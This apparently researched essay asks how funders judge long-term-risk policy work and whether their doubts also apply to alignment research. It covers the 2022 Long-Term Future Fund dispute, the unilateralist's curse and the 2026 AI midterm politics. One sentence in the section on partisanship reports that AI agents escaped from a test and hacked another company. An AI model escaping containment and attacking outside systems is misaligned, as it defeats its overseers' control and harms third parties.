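# Does policy work on long-term risks succeed? How funders judge it, and whether the same doubts apply to AI alignment research

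## What long-term policy work is and how the dispute about funding it began

Long-term policy work means trying to protect humanity's distant future by changing what governments do. It targets long-term risks, which are dangers such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or uncontrolled AI that could permanently damage that future. "Long-term" refers to how long the damage would last, so a pandemic that killed most of humanity next year would count, but an ordinary recession in 2080 would not.

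Many funders of this work come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. They therefore ask whether a policy project would do more good than other things the same money could fund. They usually compare it with technical alignment research, scientific work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

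"Policy work" covers both research and advocacy. Policy research studies what governments should do, without pressing them to do it. For example, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI study how societies could manage advanced AI. Policy advocacy directly tries to get officials or legislators to adopt a specific measure, which advocates call a policy ask. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group in the British Parliament, did this when it pressed the government to manage extreme risks better. The line between them is not sharp, since a researcher who finishes a paper on pandemic preparedness and then briefs a minister on it has moved from research to advocacy.

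Funders still care about the border. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker at the centre of the dispute, funded both organisations but held them to different standards. Its chair in 2022, Asya Bergal, said that projects involving contact with policymakers had to meet a much higher standard than research. Bergal was replying to *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022), by weeatquince, the username of Sam Hilton, a British policy advocate who had received the fund's grant for the parliamentary group.

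### From a grant to a lower risk

A donor who pays for advocacy is several steps away from the result they want. For example, a donor might fund a campaign to make DNA manufacturers check each order for the sequences of dangerous viruses. Five things have to happen for that money to do any good.

1. The grant pays for staff. The charity may not find anyone who understands both virology and the legislature.
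2. The staff reach officials who can act. Those officials may have no time for the subject, or an election may remove the one minister who was listening.
3. The government adopts the measure. Opponents may block it, or legislators may water it down until it binds only the firms that already screen their orders.
4. Agencies carry the measure out, and it lasts. The regulator may never get any inspectors, and a later government may repeal the rule.
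5. The risk falls. Somebody who wants a dangerous virus may simply order the DNA from a country without the rule.

Policy research needs one more step, since somebody has to pick up the findings and press for them.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones have worked, so the chances multiply. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had worked, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 80% per step, it would have about a 33% chance. These figures are made up, but they show how two people who differ moderately on each step can differ tenfold on the grant's chance of success. A grant with a 3% chance may still be worth funding, because the harm at stake may be enormous. But failure can also do damage, since a clumsy campaign could leave officials less willing to act than before.

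Arguments about these chances use a few terms from forecasting, which a kitchen renovation can illustrate. A builder adds up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling and tells a couple that their new kitchen will take six weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the causes and details of the case at hand. The couple then asks ten neighbours who recently put in kitchens, and seven of them waited more than ten weeks. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases like these turned out. The ten kitchens are its reference class, the past cases the forecaster treats as similar, and seven in ten is the base rate, the share of those cases that had the outcome in question.

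The builder may object that five of those neighbours also knocked down a wall, and that only two of the other five waited so long. If only the neighbours who kept their walls count, the base rate drops from 70% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about how long the ten kitchens took. Much of the disagreement about long-term plans is likewise about which past cases should count.

Finally, suppose the couple hires a project manager and the kitchen is ready in nine weeks, when it would have taken ten without the manager. The manager's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, is the one week saved rather than the whole kitchen. Similarly, a campaign for a law that the government was about to pass anyway has a counterfactual impact close to zero, even if the minister thanks the campaigners.

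### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in this field. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz has a personal fortune of about $11 billion, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds roughly another $10 billion. The couple's AI grants go to research, policy advocacy and lobbying. Coefficient Giving says it has made more than 6,000 grants since 2014, totaling over $8 billion. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported that it gave over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half from the year before, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

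But those totals are a poor measure of funding for work on long-term risk. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) records over $400 million of grants in 2025 to improve the lives of people and farm animals. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes the largest commitment of 2026, which is for charities that save and improve lives now.

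The Long-Term Future Fund was tiny by comparison. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average, according to EA Funds, which ran it. In the second half of 2021, shortly before the dispute, it gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees, according to the payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *Long-Term Future Fund*. Most of its managers had other jobs and made grants on the side. Their views probably mattered more than the fund's budget suggests, because it was one of the few funders newcomers could apply to and because it shared staff with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds later set out to separate the two, and Bergal, who had joined Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund, planned to step down as chair.

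The reasons for the closure are also relevant to policy work. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head explained that the managers had found better uses for their time and that many other funders had entered the field. There were also legal difficulties. Some of the most promising grants, including those for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed the fund, and this had begun to shape the outgoing head's decisions.

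A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. It covers AI governance as well as technical safety, but supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. Its grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The old fund's managers continued to direct about three-quarters of its remaining money, some $2.8 million. They planned to spend most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, started in 2026 to pool donors' grants.

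The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away about as much in one year as the Long-Term Future Fund did in nine. Its funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Tallinn relies on outside evaluators called recommenders, of whom there were twelve in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Of the $34.33 million in that year's round, about $29 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Tallinn openly supports policy work. Liron Shapira, one of the 2026 recommenders, put the 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million and listed liability laws, certification of large data centres and speed limits on the training of AI models among Tallinn's priorities (*URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, 2026).

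Two other organisations mainly direct other people's donations. Longview Philanthropy investigates projects on behalf of donors and runs private funds, including one for nuclear weapons policy. It is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, took in $10.8 million for its catastrophic-risk programme in 2025 and supported 15 grantees. It has become one of the largest funders of backchannel diplomacy, in this case unofficial talks connecting the United States, China and Russia. This kind of policy work doesn't aim to pass a bill, and it produces very little that an outsider can count.

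Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only part of this money would go to long-term risk, and nobody knows how much of that would go to policy. Some newer funders already request policy work specifically. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for projects on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. If funders judge policy work too favorably or too harshly, they would now misdirect far more money than they could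 have in 2022.

### The 2022 exchange

Hilton published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 12 August 2022. Hilton complained that the fund's website invited projects in "policy analysis, advocacy", and its staff had sought applications in Facebook groups for policy people, yet Hilton knew of only two grants for influencing policy: the 2019 grant to Hilton, for a project already under way, and another that the fund had never written up. Hilton also knew of five applicants whom the fund had turned down. One worked at an established think tank, three were groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and the last was a group planning a mass campaign. Hilton's own interview had included an hour of questions about why anyone should do policy work. Hilton called this evidence circumstantial and acknowledged that the fund might simply have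 seen no good projects. Hilton mainly wanted the fund to say on its website if it held policy work to a higher standard, so that applicants could go elsewhere and other donors could fill the gap.

Two of the fund's managers answered the same day. Habryka, who had conducted the interview and was probably the fund's strongest sceptic about policy, called Hilton's version of the questions a strawman and said that alignment researchers got the same kind of question. Bergal conceded most of the facts, saying that the bar was high for projects that dealt with policymakers and that the fund had made three such grants in the past year, two of them to new projects. The discussion then turned more to whether the fund's approach was right. Bergal cited the harm that a bad project could do and a shortage of good policy proposals. Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several funders in the movement, thought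 they overrated the harm. On 2 September Hilton said that the two sides had been arguing about different things, since Hilton had focused on how to manage the risks of policy projects while Bergal doubted their benefits.

Nobody in the thread established how often a campaign changes what a government does, or how much of that change would have happened anyway. It was also unclear whether the measures advocates win last, and whether they make a catastrophe less likely. Moss complained that funders judged the risks of policy projects by overall impression, without assigning probabilities, and almost never assessed the risk of doing nothing. Bergal agreed that numbers would be nice to have but said the fund had no time to produce them for every application.

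Habryka said that most people are pessimistic about most types of policy work. Linch, who also worked for the fund, replied that something similar was surely true of alignment research, and that most long-term plans of any kind will fail. Habryka largely agreed, but still thought that at least some alignment research was more likely to work than policy work, and that a bad alignment project would do less damage. Whether the evidence supports treating the two so differently is a harder question than those Hilton originally asked.

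## The case that most long-term policy work will fail or do harm

Sceptical funders make three claims about policy work: it will probably change nothing, the changes it seeks would not help much, and the attempt may do harm. In the 2022 thread that Hilton posted as weeatquince, Habryka mostly argued for the first claim and Bergal for the other two.

A funder has to weigh a campaign's chance of success, the benefit if it succeeds, and the risk of harm together. Suppose a campaign has a 3% chance of winning a measure worth 100 points of benefit, and a 10% chance of annoying officials so badly that it does 40 points of harm. The expected gain is 3 points and the expected loss is 4, so the campaign does more harm than good on average. If the measure were worth 300 points, the expected gain would be 9 and the campaign might deserve a grant. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a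 funder may turn down excellent campaigners who have a weak proposal.

### A low chance of success

Habryka was most doubtful about policy analysis inside government institutions and general attempts to get smarter people into government. Habryka had seen such projects fail a good number of times, and many policy people had told Habryka in interviews that they found it very hard to think clearly while working inside government. That would be a serious problem for these projects. For example, someone who joins a health ministry to improve pandemic planning can help only if they can still tell a good plan from a popular one after years in the job.

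Habryka also thought that a movement trying to get its own people into power was being somewhat uncooperative and making its own reasoning worse. Hilton replied that none of the rejected applicants Hilton knew of had proposed this. Habryka apologised for giving that impression and said that only some of these objections applied to Hilton's work. The objections barely apply to an outside group that presses for one specific measure. The interviews are also fairly weak evidence, since people in universities and AI companies may find it just as hard to think clearly.

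More broadly, Habryka said, "I don't think we've had really any policy successes" for the long-term future. A commenter called Kirsten objected that funders had hardly paid for any policy work. She conceded the point after Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then had gone to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and that at least another $20 million had gone to other policy projects.

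Kirsten had also suggested that cutting lead pollution, which lowers IQ, was a policy success for the long-term future. Habryka agreed that it might be a great intervention, but said that it hadn't come from people who entered policy for the sake of the distant future. Governments do sometimes adopt measures that help future generations, and Habryka's doubt was whether people who set out to cause this can do so. Hilton, admitting to bias, offered as counterexamples the parliamentary group that the fund had supported, which Hilton credited with better British risk management, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Several American states have since passed AI laws, though a law does not necessarily lower a risk.

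How much a record with no successes proves depends on the success rate one expected. If funders had backed fifteen serious campaigns by 2022, and each had a 20% chance of success, all fifteen would fail only about 4% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, all fifteen would fail about 46% of the time. Fifteen failures would therefore be good evidence against a 20% success rate but weak evidence against a 5% rate.

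Outsiders can't check the record properly. Habryka said that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants, because publicity usually harms policy projects. Habryka saw this secrecy as some evidence that the work is adversarial, and therefore as another reason to doubt it, but the secrecy also hides successes.

Habryka remarked that most people are pessimistic about most types of policy work but often optimistic about one specific type. The pessimism is therefore less damning than it would be alone, because people who favor different types can all expect most policy work to fail, and one of them may still be right about the type they favor. They could also all be wrong, but a funder who could tell the types apart would have good reason to back a few of them.

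### A shortage of good measures to ask for

Bergal did not think the fund had been turning down brilliant projects out of fear. None of the rejected projects Bergal could remember seemed to have a huge upside. The typical one asked for something that didn't seem very good and carried some risk because of the people or the plan. Many were about AI, and Bergal thought that field had few good, concrete requests to make of policymakers.

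A good policy proposal has to be specific enough for a government to act on, and it has to make a catastrophe less likely. With AI, it is often hard to tell whether a measure would reduce the risk. For example, a rule that slows down American AI companies might give researchers time to make the technology safer, but it might also let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Until somebody works out which effect is larger, even advocacy that is certain to succeed could be worth nothing. This is a good reason to pay for policy research before advocacy, and the fund regularly did so.

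Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had a similar worry. Around 2021 he wrote that it was hard to know which goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), he wrote that much had changed and offered his proposals. But the version on Open Philanthropy's website carried a warning that each idea had complicated pros and cons, and that many experts opposed it while many others supported it.

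The shortage has not gone away entirely. In the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, forecasters wrote that when they trace proposals through a detailed scenario, some that look great at first turn out to have such messy effects that it's unclear whether they would help. The forecasters felt entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies, including a select committee on artificial general intelligence.

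Hilton disagreed that good policy requests were scarce. In two years of policy work, Hilton had never run out of low-risk things to ask for, and even on AI could ask for more caution in military uses. Hilton also pointed to a database of more than 250 proposals for reducing extreme risks. A long list doesn't really answer Bergal, who doubted the quality of the proposals. Hilton conceded that AI policy in Britain had only a minimal chance of reducing the risk from AI.

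Hilton's better reply was that AI is not the only risk. Hilton guessed that AI risks were about three times as likely as biological and unknown ones, but that British policy work could address the biological and unknown risks about six times as easily. On those guesses, such work would do about twice as much good on those risks as on AI. Habryka accepted that people agree much more about which measures would help against biological risks. Linch thought it reasonable to push for many of the proposals in the Apollo report, a plan for biological defence. So Bergal's argument was fairly strong for AI policy in 2022 and much weaker for pandemics.

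### The four harms

Bergal named four ways a project that deals with policymakers could make things worse. Moss answered each the next day, and Bergal replied two days later.

The first risk was that the project might push a harmful policy. Moss answered that lobbyists, think tanks, agency staff and many others already fight over every measure, so almost nothing passes without wide support. The need for wide support often weakens good ideas, but it also stops bad ones and exposes the movement's thinking to people with other interests. Moss limited the argument to Western democracies. Bergal agreed that this harm was very unlikely for most grants, and noted that it tends to come from projects that are unusually good at getting things done. A sceptic who expects nearly every campaign to fail therefore has little reason to worry that those campaigns will pass bad laws.

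The project might also make an important issue partisan, so that one party opposes a measure only because the other supports it. Moss thought election campaigns were much more likely to do this than ordinary advocacy, and Bergal again agreed that most grants were very unlikely to do it.

They disagreed more about the third harm, making a poor impression. Officials who meet one incompetent or unrealistic campaigner may decide that everyone who worries about the distant future is like that. Moss considered this easy to avoid, because off-putting people don't get very far. The movement also had credible allies, including several billionaires and a growing number of public intellectuals. Bergal replied that people who want to meet policymakers often manage it, and that they leave an impression whether or not their proposal makes progress.

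Later events weakened Moss's point about billionaires. Three months after the exchange, the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most visible donors and later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, critics in Washington suspected that the movement's technology donors wanted safety rules to shield leading AI companies from competition. Some Black lawmakers were also wary of a movement whose members were mostly white and privileged. Even a well-run project that never mishandles a meeting with an official can inherit a bad reputation from its donors, and a strict review of applicants would not prevent that.

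Bergal's fourth harm was "taking up the space". Once one group represents future generations in a capital, others may have to work through it, even if it is mediocre. Moss said that there are many ways to reach officials and that one more organisation takes up very little room. Bergal answered that the group mostly deters other people who share the cause, because they see that it already exists and go elsewhere, or feel awkward about competing with it. Bergal had seen this happen with other projects in the movement, and not only in policy. This concern helps explain why the fund also had a higher bar for organisations, which tend to survive even if a funder later decides that they aren't worth supporting.

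Hilton thought that refusing a grant could add to the danger, because the applicant might go ahead without a good communications person, whom a nervous funder could have paid for. The fund also preferred senior applicants, but Hilton argued that they often bring political baggage, whereas junior people can work without attracting attention. Moss accepted that a full risk analysis was too much to expect of such a small fund, and that it made sense to judge policy projects mainly by their upside, but still complained that funders without such an analysis defaulted to extreme caution.

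### One rash funder or one nervous adviser

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes a more formal argument for caution when a single actor can affect everybody else. It considers a group of people who can each act alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if the action looks beneficial. Because their estimates differ, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought that a few could do little harm and brought over a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

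Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each person's estimate of it is V plus an independent random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V). With N people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

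Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would then wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. In a group of five, at least one person would do so 58% of the time, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

Funders can easily end up in this position. If five of them separately consider a plan to send inexperienced campaigners to brief ministers, the plan goes ahead as soon as one agrees to fund it. The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar internal rule. Habryka said it generally made a grant if at least one manager was excited about it, and that a manager needed a very good reason to veto a colleague's choice.

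Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in such a group should share their information, hold a vote, or each demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of their model, a person in a group of two should act only if the benefit looks greater than 0.54, and a person in a group of four only if it looks greater than 1. On this view, a higher bar for advocacy than for research makes sense, provided that bad research does less damage than bad advocacy.

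But the curse only matters where one actor can cause the harm alone. No campaign can pass a law by itself, so the curse adds little to the worry about harmful policies. It applies better to the other two harms, because a single group can make a bad impression or discourage newcomers.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the objection that history seems to contain many mavericks who did good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. One answer is that people may remember successful mavericks better than those who did damage. Another is that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. By the same reasoning, if funders already shy away from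 policy work, as Moss believed, extra caution would make things worse.

The opposite error arises when any one person can block a project, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Hilton suspected that something like this was happening to policy applicants. A manager without policy experience might ask several experts about a risky project and drop it if any of them objected. If each expert independently objects to 30% of projects, 70% of projects survive with one expert, 49% with two, and 17% with five.

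Habryka replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts, and doubted that the effect was large. But Habryka added that a negative answer from the expert would probably stop a policy or biosecurity grant, and that the managers might consult more people on policy than on other subjects. In this example, even two advisers who could each veto a project would stop about half of all projects. Advisers would not be fully independent in practice, and if they always agreed, 70% of projects would survive however many advisers the fund asked. But Bergal had noticed a surprising amount of disagreement among policy people about which projects were good.

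A veto is useful if it stops bad projects. The same model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The table compares good projects (true value +1) with bad ones (true value −1).

| Who decides | Good projects that get funded | Bad projects that get funded |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 84% | 16% |
| Five people, any of whom can approve | Nearly 100% | 58% |
| Two people, either of whom can block | 71% | 3% |
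| Five people, any of whom can block | 42% | Under 0.1% |
| Five people, by majority vote | 97% | 3% |

Two advisers with vetoes stop nearly all the bad projects here and keep most of the good ones. Five advisers with vetoes block more than half of the good projects and add almost no safety. A majority vote among the five is clearly better than either veto system, although it takes more of everyone's time and can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

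The fund would also have to find the right five people. Jordan Schneider, another commenter, suggested that it hire managers with policy experience, but pointed out that someone who knows Congress may be unable to judge a proposal aimed at part of the executive branch or at another country.

### Whether AI safety became partisan

Moss cited one piece of evidence that politics was less dangerous than funders feared. Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in 2022 on effective altruist themes, backed by two of the largest Democratic donors, and lost in the primary. Moss considered the campaign one of the riskiest things the movement had ever tried, yet said it had not politicised concern for the long-term future "basically at all". Moss offered this only as a working hypothesis. The campaign was also an easy test, since Flynn never faced a Republican opponent.

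Effective altruism has since faced much harsher attacks. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported that official accounts of the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. A White House memo from the same month called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the memo also accused it of putting "shrimp over families", and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that organisations with ties to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

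Critics have attacked funders by name. *INVESTIGATION*, in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, accused a network that included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund of engineering public support for an AI slowdown. The writer Kevin Bass alleged, in a post that drew nearly 5 million views, that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helped pay for the group that evaluates the company's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the post without checking whether it was true.

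Small advocacy grants probably didn't cause the administration's hostility. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer traced it to events at the AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. These events would have put AI into national politics even if nobody had funded a policy group.

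Still, opponents have used the effective altruism movement's money to attack a candidate. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote a state law on AI safety and then ran for Congress as a Democrat. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light regulation, ran the first advertisement against him, which linked him to groups that Bankman-Fried had funded. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called this inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had once supported effective altruist groups.

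Ordinary policy work has also attracted suspicion, which counts against Moss's view that the danger lies mainly in elections. In November 2025 a headline on the Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* page said that a nonprofit linked to the movement had "placed fellows in key government offices". Habryka had called this kind of project uncooperative.

Two well-funded groups then fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future. Anthropic helped fund Public First, which wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled.

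Those win rates are weak evidence of who had more influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. The two groups competed more directly over Bores. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him in the June primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. But the victory cost Leading the Future funding. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's employees, and the committee's only named Democratic donor later said that he would not give again.

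Both committees were bipartisan. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one run Public First together, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* shows that Leading the Future's spending benefited candidates from both parties. But Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones, several of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that many Democrats ran against the AI industry and won, while some of the industry's biggest donors gave mainly to Republicans. Democrats did well across the country that year, so it's hard to say how much AI contributed to their wins.

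Voters are much less divided than the politicians. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Pew survey from late 2025 in which Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. A Gallup poll from the same autumn found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. A year later, the pollster David Shor still found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, according to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. But AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance, so most people probably weren't choosing a party because of it.

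Republican politicians are not united either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called them "the AI party" because of Trump's position, but also noted that the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley were warning about AI's dangers. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Humans First, the group behind the letter, had roots in effective altruism. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, this made some of Trump's allies wonder whether the group was a front for wealthy donors.

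Moss was therefore right about Flynn's campaign but not worried enough about what could follow. AI safety has not split the public along party lines, but effective altruism has become a target for one party's leaders. Any law on AI would need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Advocates will almost certainly need Republican votes, and some of the groups best placed to win them now have a reason to avoid effective altruist money.

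## The case that policy work is a good bet even if most attempts fail

Supporters of policy work can accept that most campaigns fail. Their main argument is that governments are so large that one success can make up for many failures. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, made this case in *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*. He noted that the US government alone spent more on global health aid than all foundations and charities combined, excluding two large funds that rely heavily on government money. He concluded that a small percentage change in government spending could justify a huge philanthropic cost.

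### Betting on rare successes

Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 5% chance of persuading a government to move $400 million from a useless programme to stockpiles of protective equipment. On average it would move $20 million, or twenty times its cost, even though it would fail nineteen times out of twenty. If the old programme instead did half as much good per dollar as the stockpiles, the average gain would be worth only $10 million.

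Some benefits need a change in the law. Karnofsky's example was migration, which rich countries restrict even though it seems to be an extremely effective way out of poverty. Similarly, a charity can pay for research on dangerous viruses, but only a government can require every DNA manufacturer to check its orders.

Open Philanthropy built its approach on this reasoning. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy would consider supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided that a success would be big enough. He compared this to venture capital, where a few hugely successful companies make up for many that fail, and suspected that philanthropy worked the same way. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Conservative donors spent heavily on a legal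 movement with no way of knowing whether it would succeed, and it changed the American legal profession.

The comparison with venture capital is imperfect because an investor in a failed company loses only the investment, while a failed campaign can also do the kinds of harm that Bergal feared. Another problem is that Karnofsky's examples are famous successes. To find out whether risky grants are worthwhile on average, somebody would have to count the forgotten failures too.

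In 2013, Karnofsky looked for a systematic study of a large number of philanthropic efforts to change policy. He asked several specialists, including the political scientist Frank Baumgartner, and reported in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* that there seemed to be none. He found many individual claims of success, but the biggest were generally the hardest to check.

One of them was a campaign against smoking by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity. It started in 1991, showed little progress until after 1996, and eventually cost about $700 million. According to the foundation's own evaluation, it reduced the number of smokers by an estimated 5.3 million to 14.2 million. If the reduction was 10 million, the campaign cost about $70 per person, which would make it competitive with the best charities GiveWell knew of. Karnofsky had not checked the figures.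 But even if the foundation deserved only a tenth of the credit, the cost would be $700 per person, which is still cheap for preventing years of ill health.

The smoking campaign is encouraging for patient funders, who would have seen almost no results in the first five years. It is weaker evidence about work on long-term risks, because the foundation could see each year whether fewer people were smoking, while a group that works on engineered pandemics has no similar measure of whether extinction has become less likely.

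### Why influence is so cheap

Karnofsky also gave a rough reason for optimism, that money seems to go further in politics than elsewhere. Lobbying spending in the United States was about $3 billion a year. Global health aid came to about $30 billion, and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spent about the same. A donor with $1 billion a year would add about 3% to global health aid, but could spend a third as much as all American lobbying combined, or more than the top 18 American think tanks combined. Karnofsky warned that the comparison might be unfair or irrelevant for many reasons. It shows how much a donor must spend to be a large player in politics, but large players can still fail to get the policies they want.

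The low spending on lobbying is an example of the Tullock puzzle. In 1972 Gordon Tullock asked why businesses spend so little on political influence when governments have so much to give away. The US government spent about $3.5 trillion in 2013, more than a thousand times the lobbying total. If a dollar of lobbying reliably brought in $100 of subsidies, companies should have kept spending until an extra dollar brought in only about a dollar.

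Perhaps they had already reached that point. Politicians also have to please voters, party leaders and rival lobbyists, so extra money may change very little. If so, companies spend little because the returns are low, and a philanthropist who spends $1 billion will get little for it too.

But companies may also spend too little on lobbying because they hope that others will pay. A tax break for all steelmakers helps even the ones that never hired a lobbyist. This problem is far worse for future generations, because most of the people who would benefit from a safer world haven't been born and can't contribute.

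Even if lobbying is a bad investment for companies, it can be a good one for a philanthropist. Suppose $10 million of lobbying adds one percentage point to the chance of a rule that makes hospitals stockpile masks. If the rule would be worth $200 million to mask manufacturers, their expected gain is only $2 million, so they don't lobby for it. But if it would be worth $20 billion to the public, the expected public gain is $200 million. We can infer from the manufacturers' reluctance that influence is expensive, but not that the public would get poor value.

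I find this a convincing reply to the puzzle for measures that nobody has much reason to oppose.

The argument is weaker for AI laws, because companies that would bear the cost have a strong reason to fund the opposition. It also depends on that one percentage point, for which supporters rarely have good evidence.

### What £35,000 bought in Britain

The best-documented example is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, where Hilton worked. Such groups are informal clubs of British legislators with no power of their own, and charities or companies often pay for their staff. In the 2022 exchange, Hilton said this one produced about one policy change every nine months, at a cost of about £35,000 each.

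The figure comes from two reports by the group's own staff. According to the first, the APPG for Future Generations spent about £38,000 in the 15 months to May 2020 and had one significant success. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, reported that it spent about £63,500 over the next 13 months and had two more successes. That makes three successes in 28 months for about £101,500, or about £34,000 each.

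None of the three was a new law. In a later review, *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), Hilton estimated the chance that each would not have happened without the group.

| What the group counted as a success | Chance that it needed the group | What had come of it by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A House of Lords committee on how Britain prepares for extreme risks (2020) | 67% | The government responded positively to many of its suggestions |
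| A government promise to review how it assesses risks (2021) | 67% | A more detailed public list of national risks, with some risks assessed over five years instead of two |
| Scottish plans for a commissioner to protect future generations (2021) | 95% | No commissioner, and little prospect of one soon |

Hilton gave the first two a joint estimate. Hilton also estimated the group's share of the outside work on each change, which is separate from whether the group was necessary. If two people carry a piano that neither could lift alone, each does half the work, but both are necessary. Hilton cut the group's share from 95% to 45% for Scotland, and from 85% to 50% for the risk review, because other organisations had done much of the work of holding the governments to their promises.

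A harsher calculation would leave out Scotland, count the other two successes at 67% each, and use the £80,000 that the first period would have cost if staff had been paid what they could earn elsewhere. That comes to about £107,000 per success, three times the original figure. This is still a small sum for improving how a country prepares for disasters, if the change makes the country safer. But the improvements were modest. The public list still leaves out very unlikely catastrophes such as supervolcanoes, and Hilton found no sign that the government had kept a promise to invite outside experts to challenge its assessments.

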